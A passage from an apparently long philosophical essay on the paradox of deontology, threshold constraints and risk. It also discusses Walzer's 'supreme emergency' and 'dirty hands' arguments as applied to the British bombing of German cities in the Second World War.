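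An experiment by Falk and Szech (2013), which Wu and Gerstenberg discuss, comes closer to George's choice. Participants could accept money in return for the death of a mouse, and more of them were willing to do so in a market trade than when they decided alone. In a market, traders can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they do not. Markets differ from individual decisions in other ways too, so this thought may not explain the whole effect. But if it explains part of it, people are more willing to act when they believe someone else would act in their place, and by acting they become the replacements that others expect.

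## Killing one person to prevent five killings

An absolutist would not let Wisor's Captain Responsible lead the raid, even though hundreds of people would then die instead of a handful. A moderate deontologist would probably let him, but might still forbid a surgeon from killing one patient to stop a colleague from killing two. Both believe in side constraints, so both have to explain how killing can be wrong when it would lead to fewer killings, a difficulty philosophers call the paradox of deontology.

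In *The Paradox of Deontology*, Bruns (2021) describes a case in which a villain ties five strangers to a railway track, sends a trolley towards them and runs away. A passer-by on a footbridge could save them by pushing a very large man onto the track. The fall would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley.

The more familiar version has no villain, so a passer-by who refuses to push can say that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent an accident. With a villain, the passer-by can no longer give that answer, because the five deaths would be murders too. Bruns alters another well-known case in the same way. A surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If she refuses, a colleague will kill two different patients and save the same five. The five survive either way, so she is choosing only between one killing and two, but many people think she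 still must not kill.

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether this was irrational. If violations of rights matter so much, why not minimize them? He called a morality with that aim a utilitarianism of rights. It would require the passer-by to push, because one murder is fewer than five. Nozick instead defended side constraints, which forbid each person to violate rights even when doing so would reduce the total number of violations. People who use the worse-actor argument usually rely on something close to the utilitarianism of rights, so they need Nozick's question to have no good answer.

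### Bystanders, captives and one's own victims

The man on the footbridge is a bystander. The villain does not threaten him, and if the passer-by does nothing he will walk home.

In an example by Bernard Williams, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the other one himself. The person he would shoot is already in danger, because the captain in charge plans to execute all twenty as a warning to anyone else who might protest against the government. The captain offers Jim the shot as a privilege for an honoured visitor, and the captives and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

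The person Jim shoots would lose at most a few minutes of life. Before Jim picks anyone, each captive is certain to die if Jim refuses to shoot and has a one in twenty chance of dying if he agrees, so each has a selfish reason to want him to agree. The man on the footbridge has no such reason to want to be pushed, because he will live if nobody pushes him. A deontologist can therefore permit Jim to shoot and still forbid the passer-by to push the man.

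Some deontologists make similar exceptions in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a rescuer roped to someone who is about to fall to his death and drag the rescuer with him. On this view, the rescuer may cut the rope because he only speeds up a death that was about to happen. Some deontologists would also let a person choose which of several villagers somebody else will execute, because choosing the victim is not the same as killing him. Jim would go further, because he would fire the gun himself.

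Everyone dies eventually, so the exception has to be limited to cases where "he would have died anyway" means something like "very soon, and from the same threat". Tadros's jelly-bean version also suggested that Jim can't justify the killing on that ground alone, and that he must also be saving the other nineteen.

Most uses of the worse-actor argument fall between Jim's case and the footbridge case. Some of the villagers who die in Captain Responsible's raid are like Jim's captives, because Captain Reckless would have killed them anyway, while others would have escaped him and are like the man on the footbridge. Neither captain can tell in advance which villagers are in which group. George the chemist's case is even less like Jim's, because nobody knows whom his laboratory might one day harm.

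In other cases, the agent would be preventing killings of his own. Bruns takes an example from the American philosopher Frances Kamm. A man has planted a bomb in a busy shopping mall and now regrets it. Five strangers are within range, and he can save them only by pushing a sixth onto the bomb. No one else is about to do something worse. Philosophers commonly take deontologists to forbid this killing too, even though the bomber would then kill one person instead of five.

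Some deontologists disagree. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that people have a duty to violate some rights when that is the only way to stop themselves from later violating more rights that are at least as important. He derives this duty from widely accepted rules about choosing consistently over time. On his view, a person might have to kill to prevent his own later killings but may not kill to prevent someone else's.

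### Scheffler's objection

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler sharpened Nozick's question in a 1985 article. He was not a standard consequentialist. *Deontological Ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises his earlier book as arguing that we can defend a permission to do less than what is best, but not a constraint that sometimes forbids doing what is best.

His objection, as Bruns sets it out, starts from a principle of ordinary rationality. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option. Deontologists must think it preferable that no killings happen, or they could not explain why it is wrong to kill for money. Yet in some situations they tell people to act in a way that results in more killings.

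Bruns discusses a reply by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that the passer-by cannot prevent every killing, whatever she does. She could minimize the number of killings, but that is a different goal, which deontologists have not accepted. Bruns compares this to the children's game Operation, in which a player loses by touching the metal edge once, and further touches make no difference.

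The comparison is hard to accept for murder. Someone who hoped that nobody would be murdered today still has every reason to prefer one murder to five once that is no longer possible. Bruns's better reply is that deontologists need not set people any goal of this kind. They expect fewer killings if people refrain from killing, but that is not why they think killing is wrong.

This clears deontologists of inconsistency but does not explain what could matter enough to outweigh four additional deaths. Bruns treats these as separate problems, which he calls the rationality paradox and the value paradox, and he thinks most defenses of constraints address only the first.

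### Responsibility for one's own acts

Many deontologists answer that morality gives each person a special responsibility for what she herself does. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, imagines a person who could violate someone's rights and thereby stop two others from doing the same. All three have the same obligation not to violate anyone's rights, and she does not fulfil hers by making the others fulfil theirs. Parents' obligations work similarly, in that a father may save his own child even if he could have saved two children who are not his.

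Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what a person is specially responsible for. Some say it is what she intends, which leads to the doctrine of double effect. Others say it is what she causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some who emphasise causing think that a man may drive terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman if they will otherwise kill his family, because he only enables the killing, although he may not kill the policeman himself. Someone who supplies weapons or expertise could also say that he only enables killing, so a constraint of this sort might not apply to him. Christensen's charge of complicity would then need some other basis.

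Critics of this answer object that the passer-by seems to care more about her own record than about five lives. Williams and Glover argued over the same charge in George's case.

If each person should mainly avoid being a killer, the bomber himself has a strong reason to push the sixth stranger onto the bomb, because he will then have killed one person instead of five. Johnson (2019) examines this problem in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*. One could reply that each person is responsible above all for what she does now. But then the bomber has to treat killing one person now as more important than the five killings his bomb will cause in a few minutes, and it is unclear why the timing should matter so much.

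### Inviolability

Kamm starts from the victim instead. As Bruns explains her view, people have a moral status, which she calls inviolability, that makes it wrong to kill them for the benefit of others. The five people on the track have the same status as the man on the bridge. They keep it even if the villain murders them, because what he does to them is still wrong. But if it were permissible for the passer-by to push the man, nobody would have this status, including the five, so permitting people to kill in order to reduce killings would not protect more inviolability.

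This explains why deontologists are not irrational, since people do not become more inviolable when there are fewer murders. It also applies to the bomber's case, because the sixth stranger is inviolable no matter who planted the bomb.

The main objection is that constraints also make people less saveable. If nobody may kill the man on the bridge, the five have no claim on the passer-by to save them by killing him. Kamm needs to show that protection from being sacrificed matters more than a stronger claim to rescue. If the six did not know which of them would be on the bridge, each would have five chances in six of being on the track, and might well give up some inviolability to be easier to save. Bruns argues that the objection fails against someone who gives people's moral standing priority over what happens to them. This reply is consistent, but a critic who doubts that priority will want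 an independent reason to accept it.

Another worry is wishful thinking. Even if it would be good for people to be inviolable, it does not follow that they are. Inviolability may also matter less to the people who are supposed to have it than philosophers assume. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, Carlsmith makes this objection to another deontological distinction, between doing harm and allowing it, arguing that it is not important in the right way to the potential victims. The people on the track could similarly ask what use their inviolability is if the villain is about to kill them anyway.

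### What the agent owes the victim

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, combines the two approaches by basing constraints on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. On such an account, the man on the bridge would have a complaint against the passer-by, because she would be the one who killed him. The five would have equally serious complaints, but against the villain. Steuwer claims that this avoids the charge of excessive self-concern and also explains why people may not minimise their own violations.

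His answer to the charge of self-concern is plausible. A passer-by who refuses to push because of what she owes the man is thinking about him, not her own record. The bomber's case is harder because all six strangers would be his victims, so he stands in the same relation to each of them. That relation alone does not explain why he should spare the sixth. He would also need to believe that owing the same to five others does not weaken what he owes the sixth. This may be right, but critics of constraints deny something close to it, so it needs its own defence.

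These accounts explain why the man on the bridge has a special kind of claim more convincingly than they prove that his claim always prevails. None of them shows that five lives could never outweigh the constraint, so moderate deontology remains possible.

### How many lives are enough?

In *Deontology*, Rawling calls the constraints that moderate deontologists accept "threshold constraints". Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, gives two cases. Leona, a surgeon, could kill a healthy patient to save five. Janik learns that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston, and he can stop them only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, which would kill the bystander. Absolutists forbid both killings, while moderates allow only Janik's.

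Some critics say that moderates are really consequentialists who require a large benefit before they permit killing. Others say that moderates respect people only until enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that once the threshold is reached, moderates treat the person whose death would save others as an "expendable resource".

Johnson answers that the constraint still applies above the threshold. She borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. Janik infringes the constraint but does not violate it. To show that the distinction is more than verbal, Johnson compares him with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. The bomb in Janik's case threatens 10,001 people, so he too saves a net 10,000 lives.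 People would admire Claudia if she acted gladly and without hesitation, but they would be disturbed if Janik did. He should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, and he may owe reparations, even though he did nothing wrong overall. Wisor reaches a similar conclusion about people who act to keep out someone worse.

A consequentialist might accept all this as a description of a good character. People who could kill cheerfully would be dangerous, so there are practical reasons to want Janik to feel remorse whether or not a constraint applies to him. Johnson's argument therefore requires the remorse to be a fitting response to the dead man, not just a useful habit.

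The more familiar objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose it is 1,000 lives. Janik may not kill to save 999 people, but he may if one more walks into the danger zone. It is hard to believe that one newcomer could change whether Janik may kill someone else. A person who wanted permission to kill could even get it by luring the newcomer there. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the related point that it may be easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people.

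Moderates can reply that many real differences have no exact boundary. There is no precise number of hairs below which a man is bald, but some men are clearly bald. Moderates can also drop the idea that the constraint suddenly gives way. The number of deaths that a killing must prevent to be permissible may be vague, and it may depend on how the victim dies, whether he would have died anyway and what he has agreed to. It would then be low in Jim's case and much higher in the passer-by's. This makes the newcomer less puzzling, since he adds a little to a reason that was already strong. But it also makes the view look more like ordinary weighing in which killing counts especially heavily, which revives the charge that moderates are consequentialists.

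Johnson defends having a threshold by arguing that respect for people's dignity also requires taking seriously those whom one's inaction would harm. This explains why there should be a threshold but not how high it should be. That gap may matter more in practice than in theory, because a person with a strong reason to act can always set the threshold just below the number of lives he expects to save. Governments are even more tempted to do this in wartime, when they can appeal to what political philosophers call supreme emergency.

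### What bystanders should hope for

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, asks in *Preference and Prevention* (2025) what everyone else should want the person on the footbridge to do, rather than what she should do. An earlier draft, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), contains the core of his argument.

Robust deontologists, in his terms, think that bystanders should generally prefer people to respect constraints. Quiet deontologists think that constraints give reasons only to the person choosing, and that everyone else should hope, as a utilitarian would, that she does whatever has the best results.

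Chappell thinks deontologists have good reasons to be robust. If human dignity matters, it should matter to bystanders as well as to the person tempted to violate it. Robust deontologists can also answer the charge of self-indulgence, because they do not want anyone to kill, so they are not just protecting themselves. A quiet deontologist, however, has to accept that a perfectly moral person will sometimes do things everyone else should regret.

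Chappell then argues that the robust view leads to a contradiction. Five murderers are each about to kill one victim, and a person he calls Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. He compares four outcomes.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | What happens to the other five | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | They die | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person to save them | They live | 1 |
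| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to save them | They die | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | They die | 6 |

The argument goes as follows:

1. Protagonist acts wrongly if he kills one person to prevent five killings. So a robust deontologist prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. Once Protagonist has killed, it matters enormously whether he succeeds. So One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly better than Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the badness of one ordinary murder.
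3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same six people die, and Protagonist at least meant well.
4. It follows that Five Killings is vastly better than Six Killings.
5. But these two outcomes differ by exactly one ordinary murder, so Five Killings cannot be vastly better.

If each ordinary murder lowers the score by 1 and Six Killings scores 0, then Five Killings scores 1. One Killing to Prevent Five must score less than 1, because the robust deontologist thinks it is worse than Five Killings. Failed Prevention scores at least 0. So success scores less than 1 point higher than failure, although it saves five lives. In the published version, Chappell shows that the contradiction remains even if deontologists allow bystanders to prefer Five Killings but do not require them to.

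Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who defends constraints, had already accepted a related conclusion in 2018: that two random murders would be preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. He explained that if only a wrongful killing can save people, ethically "the damage has been done", and killing another person only makes things worse. Chappell replies that little would then be gained by saving the five, an implication he finds unacceptable.

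Readers of the draft offered other replies. One pointed out that Protagonist acts just as wrongly whether or not he succeeds. Chappell agrees, but he is asking which outcome people should prefer, and two equally wrong acts can have very different outcomes. Another reader believed in constraints but would rather see one killing than five, which avoids the contradiction by giving up step 1. Chappell answered that anyone who shares the utilitarian's preferences about what people should do has conceded most of the dispute.

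According to Chappell's later essay *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, most deontologists did this. Almost all who gave him feedback accepted the quiet view, and he names only Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists were obviously quiet.

A robust deontologist could also question whether all four outcomes belong on one scale. She is comparing Protagonist's options when she prefers that he refrain, but comparing two ways things might go after he has chosen when she hopes the rescue succeeds. If these are different kinds of preference, they need not combine as they do in step 4. But she would then have no consistent ranking of the four outcomes, and she would have to say which one she would choose if she could.

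Chappell's argument makes constraints much less influential, but it does not show that they are false, since quiet deontologists escape it. In his essay on voting, a robot will push a man in front of a trolley if a majority of onlookers vote for it. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the rest are quiet deontologists. Chappell argues that the deontologists should abstain, because they want the robot to push the man and only want to avoid taking part. He thinks they should likewise stop opposing policies that would do good. That may go too far. If a quiet deontologist believes that people who violate rights for the sake of good results are usually mistaken about the results, she has a practical reason to defend constraints in public.

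The quiet view oddly implies that George's wife and his older colleague should hope he takes the weapons job, even if taking it would be wrong, provided he would slow the research down. Their hopes would not justify his taking the job, but he could not expect anyone else to be glad if he refused it.

### Small chances of killing

In all these cases the killer knows that someone will die. Most dangerous acts carry only a risk of killing somebody, and a constraint that forbade every such risk would forbid driving. Nozick devoted a chapter of his book to this problem. Reason's review of the book, also titled *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, contrasts serious risks with the risk a man takes by standing on one foot on his own land across from his neighbour's rose bush. He might fall on the roses, but he has not violated anyone's rights.

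An absolutist could set a probability threshold, for example that a person may kill in defence of others only if she is at least 95 per cent sure that her target is not innocent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that this approach causes problems. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. If he intends to kill them, shooting him is legitimate defence of others, but if he has no idea what he is about to do, shooting him means killing an innocent man.

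Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each about to bury a different group of ten. The chance that each skier is a murderer is 0.96, and the two chances are independent. Each skier passes the 0.95 test, so it is permissible to shoot either one alone. But the chance that both are murderers is only 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. Shooting both therefore carries a chance of nearly 0.08 of killing at least one innocent person, which is more than the 0.05 that the absolutist allows, so it is not permissible to shoot both.

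The absolutist could lower the threshold to 0.92, but the problem would return with three skiers, since 0.96 cubed is about 0.88. If she insisted on certainty instead, she could hardly ever defend anyone.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that deontologists care about individuals and need not add up the risks to different people. Each skier is entitled not to be shot unless the evidence against him is strong enough. Here it is strong enough against both, so shooting both is permissible. This fits the idea that constraints protect each person separately, but it becomes uncomfortable as the numbers grow. If there are a hundred skiers, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the shooter should expect to kill about four innocent people and has a 98 per cent chance of killing at least one. Criminal courts accept something similar,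 since they convict one defendant at a time and some of the people they convict are innocent.

Seth Lazar, in *In Dubious Battle* (2018), rejects the probability threshold. He thinks deontologists should use decision theory and let the objection to an act grow in proportion to the chance that it wrongs someone. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as much as failing to prevent 50 deaths, and that each skier has a 0.04 chance of being innocent. Shooting one skier then counts as 0.04 × 50, or 2, against ten lives saved. Shooting both counts as 4 against twenty. Both sides double, so two shots that are permissible separately are also permissible together.

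This works for moderates, who can give the constraint a finite weight. For an absolutist who gave it infinite weight, even a tiny chance of killing an innocent person would outweigh everything else. Lazar and Graham, in their paper on decision theory for deontologists, add that infringing a constraint as the lesser evil is often permissible but not required. Someone may therefore decline to shoot even when shooting would pass the test.

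Moderates also face a puzzle about combinations of acts. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that two acts can each be wrong although doing both is permissible. In his example, torturers are giving electric shocks to two prisoners, and a woman finds two dials. One dial increases the first prisoner's pain and reduces the second prisoner's by twice as much. The other does the reverse. Turning just one dial harms one prisoner to help the other, which moderates usually forbid when so little is at stake. Turning both leaves each prisoner in less pain than before. Huemer thinks consequentialists have the most natural solution, since they would approve of turning either dial alone.

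Whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several may depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. In Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2022), a person on a footbridge can save several people by pushing one, but nobody knows which of them would be pushed, as if they were all hidden in suitcases. If there are six of them, pushing cuts each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. Ex-ante deontologists judge the act by these chances, so they would push here, but not if they could see who would be pushed. Ex-post deontologists would not push in either case, because they know somebody will be the victim. Jim's captives are in a similar position before he chooses, which may be why even many deontologists think he may shoot.

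### Risking the harm one hopes to prevent

These answers matter most when an act might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Suppose a government fears that a hostile state will release a deadly virus. The government wants to grow the virus in its own laboratory to develop a vaccine, but the virus might escape.

The expected-harm test from the first section can be adapted to this case, with the hostile state as the rival, so that q is its chance of causing a disaster if the government does nothing and r its chance if the government goes ahead. Let a be the chance that the government's own laboratory causes an equally bad disaster. If only expected harm matters, the government may go ahead when a is less than q − r. A moderate who follows Lazar would give extra weight, w, to harm that the government itself causes. The condition then becomes

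w × a < q − r.

Suppose that q is 0.10, r is 0.03 and a is 0.02. The work reduces the danger from the hostile state by 0.07. It passes if w is 1 or 3 but fails if w is 10, since 10 times 0.02 is 0.20, which is more than 0.07. So two people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about the laboratory if they disagree about how much worse it is to cause a disaster than to let one happen. They may also disagree about whether an accidental escape should get as much weight as a deliberate killing. Many deontologists would give it much less.

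An absolutist who used only a probability threshold would get strange results. If her limit were 0.05, she would forbid the work when a was 0.06, even if the work would cut the chance of an attack from 0.95 to almost nothing.

It also matters who would be in danger. If an escape would threaten the same people as an attack, the work lowers everyone's chance of disaster from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. An ex-ante deontologist would probably accept that, since nobody has reason to object in advance. If an escape would kill only the laboratory's neighbours, and the hostile state would never have attacked them, the government is asking them to bear a new risk for others, which makes their position more like that of the man on the footbridge than that of Jim's captives.

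Governments rarely do such work only once. If a regulator approves ten separate experiments because each has only a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. Each experiment stays below a limit of 5 per cent, but together they are more likely to cause a disaster than the hostile state was.

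## Bombing German cities to prevent a Nazi victory

In 1940, Britain may have faced a disaster large enough for a moderate deontologist to permit killing innocent people to prevent it. Germany had just defeated France and seemed likely to win the war, and later that year the British began bombing German cities. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that the danger could justify the bombing for about two years but not afterwards. He also thought the bombing was a crime even while it was justified, which is harder to make sense of.

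### The decision and the alternatives

A June 1940 directive required British bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, their orders were to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they had to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. The declared purpose was to break civilian morale. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended attacking working-class housing and thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

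Bombers were Britain's only way to attack Germany itself. They could fly effectively only at night, when crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. According to a 1941 study that Walzer cites, about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or about two in every nine sent out, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A crew aiming at a factory would probably miss it and might well hit homes.

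The government could have waited. Some in the armed forces wanted to use the bombers to support troops, who were mostly on the defensive, and to postpone the offensive until conditions improved. Conditions improved when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and the United States entered the war that December. Navigation also got better quickly, and before the invasion of France in June 1944 the bombers gave priority to specific military targets. Walzer reports that many experts believe the war might have ended sooner if the air force had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. But the raids on cities continued into 1945, when British and American aircraft destroyed much of Dresden although Germany had virtually lost.

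The British campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. According to Walzer, the great majority of the civilians died after the danger of a German victory had passed.

### Doing right by doing wrong

Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), published four years before his book on war, describes politicians who do the right thing and are still guilty of a wrong. He called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In one of his examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who controls votes. In the other, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony's capital to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four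 hours. The army holds a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician orders him tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

Walzer thinks that the politician is right to give the order but commits a moral crime by giving it. Augustine thought that a good soldier would be saddened by killing in a just war, but Augustine's soldier had done nothing wrong. The politician has, so he should believe that he is guilty and not just feel sad. Walzer thinks we should want leaders who would give such an order and believe they were guilty. A leader who would never give one may fail the people who depend on him, and a leader who could give one with an easy conscience would probably do it too often.

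Utilitarians disagree, because they think a person who has chosen the best available outcome has nothing to feel guilty about. Some of them treat moral rules as summaries of what has usually worked, so breaking a rule in an unusual case is not wrong. Walzer replies that people who break moral rules don't talk this way. They offer justifications, which deny fault, but also excuses, which admit it. When Hamlet says that he must be cruel only to be kind, he claims a good purpose but also concedes that he is being cruel.

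The philosopher R. M. Hare defended guilt on utilitarian grounds, because people who feel it will be slower to break good rules. Walzer answers that someone who thought his guilt was merely useful would probably stop feeling it. He also thinks it unfair to encourage guilt in people who are innocent. His example is a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the blanks are a kindness to the squad. But if one member believed the prisoner was innocent, took part for some overriding reason, and was comforted by the blanks, we would doubt that he took his belief seriously. The example shows that guilt depends on what people believe about their acts, but not that those beliefs are true. A utilitarian will say that a man who shoots for a good enough reason is wrong to think himself guilty.

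Walzer considers three views of what should happen to such a politician afterwards. Machiavelli, who taught that a good man in politics must learn how not to be good, offered him glory if he succeeded but did not say what he should think of himself. The German sociologist Max Weber described a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul for politics and suffers for it. Walzer values the suffering but does not trust it, because the hero decides for himself how much to suffer and may be a hypocrite. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill for their cause and then willingly accept execution. Walzer finds this view extreme but likes it best, because it makes people ask what penalty would fit the crime. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break the law for moral reasons and accept the punishment, but there is nobody to punish a head of government.

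Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942, did suffer a sort of penalty. Other well-known commanders received peerages after the war and he did not. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the dead pilots of Fighter Command, but when Walzer wrote it had none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. Walzer thinks that the snub helped a little to restore the rule against killing civilians. But Churchill had approved the policy that Harris carried out, and Churchill never admitted that it was wrong. Walzer would have preferred him to tell the public what had been done so that they would survive, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

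### When an emergency is supreme

Walzer's candidate could dirty his hands to win an election, but Walzer sets a much higher standard for killing civilians in war. He borrows Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A government about to lose some territory does not meet this standard, however near the defeat, and neither does one facing a horrifying danger in the distant future. Even in a supreme emergency, a government may attack the innocent only if it has no other reasonable way to escape the danger.

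Walzer is arguing against Stanley Baldwin's looser view, expressed in 1932, that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. He points out that people sometimes accept death rather than harm the innocent, and that we often think they should. Political leaders differ because they would be sacrificing their countrymen and not just themselves. He thinks a Nazi victory was horrifying enough, since Nazism threatened everything decent in people's lives. With some hesitation, he would say the same of a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation.

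The two conditions give different answers at different points in the war.

| Period | How close was a Nazi victory? | What else could Britain do? | Walzer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to spring 1940 | Not close, as far as anyone knew | Rely on its navy and the French army | No emergency yet |
| Summer 1940 to the end of 1941 | Apparently very close | Wait, or use the bombers defensively | Supreme emergency |
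| First half of 1942 | Still a serious danger | Wait for Soviet and American forces to take effect | Supreme emergency, about to end |
| Summer 1942 to 1944 | Less and less likely | Fight with strong allies and hit military targets | No emergency |
| 1945 | Out of the question | Finish the war by ordinary means | No emergency |

Churchill first spoke of a supreme emergency in 1939, before the danger was close. He wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war. Walzer thinks the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avoid defeat.

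It is less clear when the emergency ended. Walzer dates it from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* takes him to mean that it ended around the end of 1941. The difference matters because Cherwell made his recommendation in 1942, and the rule against aiming at factories was in force by early that year. If the emergency ended with 1941, it could not excuse Cherwell's plan.

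In July 1942 Churchill wrote that when Britain was fighting alone, it had planned to win by shattering Germany from the air, but that Soviet successes and American help had since opened other possibilities. He still thought it would be a mistake to give up the original idea. Harris and others argued from then on that the raids would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer answers that a government may override the rights of civilians to escape a catastrophic defeat, but not to win sooner or with fewer deaths.

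His case for the first two years also has a weakness. He asks us to suppose that Germany's eventual defeat would have been far less likely without the raids, but declines to say by how much. He also holds that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. The expected-harm test suggests that the justification depended on how much the raids changed the odds. Cutting the chance of a German victory from 90 per cent to 89 would have achieved less than cutting it from 50 to 40, although the danger was greater in the first case. His argument therefore makes the bombing most justifiable around 1941, when the bombers were least effective and most crews could not get within five miles of their targets.

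Walzer would reply that leaders have to wager, and that they may act without being sure if they study the case closely, take the best advice and look for alternatives. Churchill does not clearly pass this test. In September 1940 he said that the bombers alone provided the means of victory, and Walzer thinks nobody had a right to be that certain.

### Is the idea coherent?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought it was a contradiction to say that bombing a city was both right and wrong. On his view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and he will feel guilty without being guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with a reply by Michael Stocker, who thinks that moral conflicts often involve an obligation a person can't meet, and that the failure to meet it still counts against what he did.

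One could also avoid the contradiction by saying that morality forbade the bombing but some non-moral necessity overrode morality. That is coherent, but it gives up the claim that the leaders were morally justified. Walzer sometimes appeals instead to the special duties of political leaders, whose first task is to protect their community. The encyclopedia objects that the duties of a role normally give way to more general ones. For example, a Californian court held that a counsellor whose client planned to kill a former girlfriend should have warned her or her family, despite the duty of confidentiality. Walzer's argument requires the leaders' duty to override even the rule against killing the innocent.

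Moderate deontologists can avoid the paradox more simply by saying that the danger in 1940 was above the threshold. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015) similarly argues that the ordinary principles for justified violations of rights already cover supreme emergencies. If so, the dirty hands view would add only regret to moderate deontology.

That seems right as a guide to which raids to order, since the two views can permit the same ones. They disagree about what should happen afterwards. Johnson's Janik, who kills a bystander to stop the nuclear devices, has done nothing wrong overall, whereas Walzer's leader has committed a crime and ought to be punished. Punishing someone for doing what he should have done is odd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the punishers would then have dirty hands themselves and need punishing in turn. A public admission and compensation, like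 those Wisor asks of people who act in place of someone worse, would achieve most of what Walzer wants without this difficulty.

In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu objects that Walzer thinks leaders have dirty hands only when they intend to kill innocent people. The Allies also killed many French civilians while aiming at military targets in occupied France. If Neu is right, leaders who can foresee such deaths have dirty hands too, and switching from cities to oil refineries would have reduced the guilt without removing it.

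### Who decides that there is an emergency?

Governments at war are bad judges of how much danger they are in, as Churchill's use of the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939 suggests. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that the exception contradicts Walzer's own commitment to rights, slides into utilitarianism and weakens the protection of civilians. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, arguing that the exception is narrow and fits his belief in more than one source of moral value. As written, the exception is narrow, and it would have required Churchill to stop the bombing in 1942. But it may not restrain leaders much, because it depends on them noticing that their emergency is over and then giving up a weapon they believe in.

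The horror condition is also vague. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer wrote that only the death of the community would meet it. This could mean the killing of its members or the end of their way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many peoples have maintained some kind of life under foreign occupation, and doubts that avoiding occupation could justify slaughter. Walzer has also said that stateless groups might be justified in using terrorism, but only against genocidal oppression. He did not hold Britain to this standard, since a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British.

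*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether, if Britain could claim an emergency, its enemies could too. Lund takes the exception to apply only to nations fighting a just war, which would rule out Nazi Germany. But most governments think their wars are just, so the restriction would not stop many of them from claiming the exception.

Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists are absolutists. Absolutists would not allow anyone to bomb cities, and they hold that leaders who refused to do so would have done nothing wrong even if Germany had won. Walzer answers that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice their countrymen. An absolutist can reply that leaders had no right to sacrifice German children either.

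People sometimes keep to a moral rule even when survival is at stake. Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen, recorded in her diary an argument with a fellow prisoner who thought survival came before morality in the camp. She rejected this because it would have meant betraying her principles to save her life. But she was speaking only of her own life, whereas the British government, by keeping to such a rule, would have risked the lives of millions of people who might not have agreed to it.

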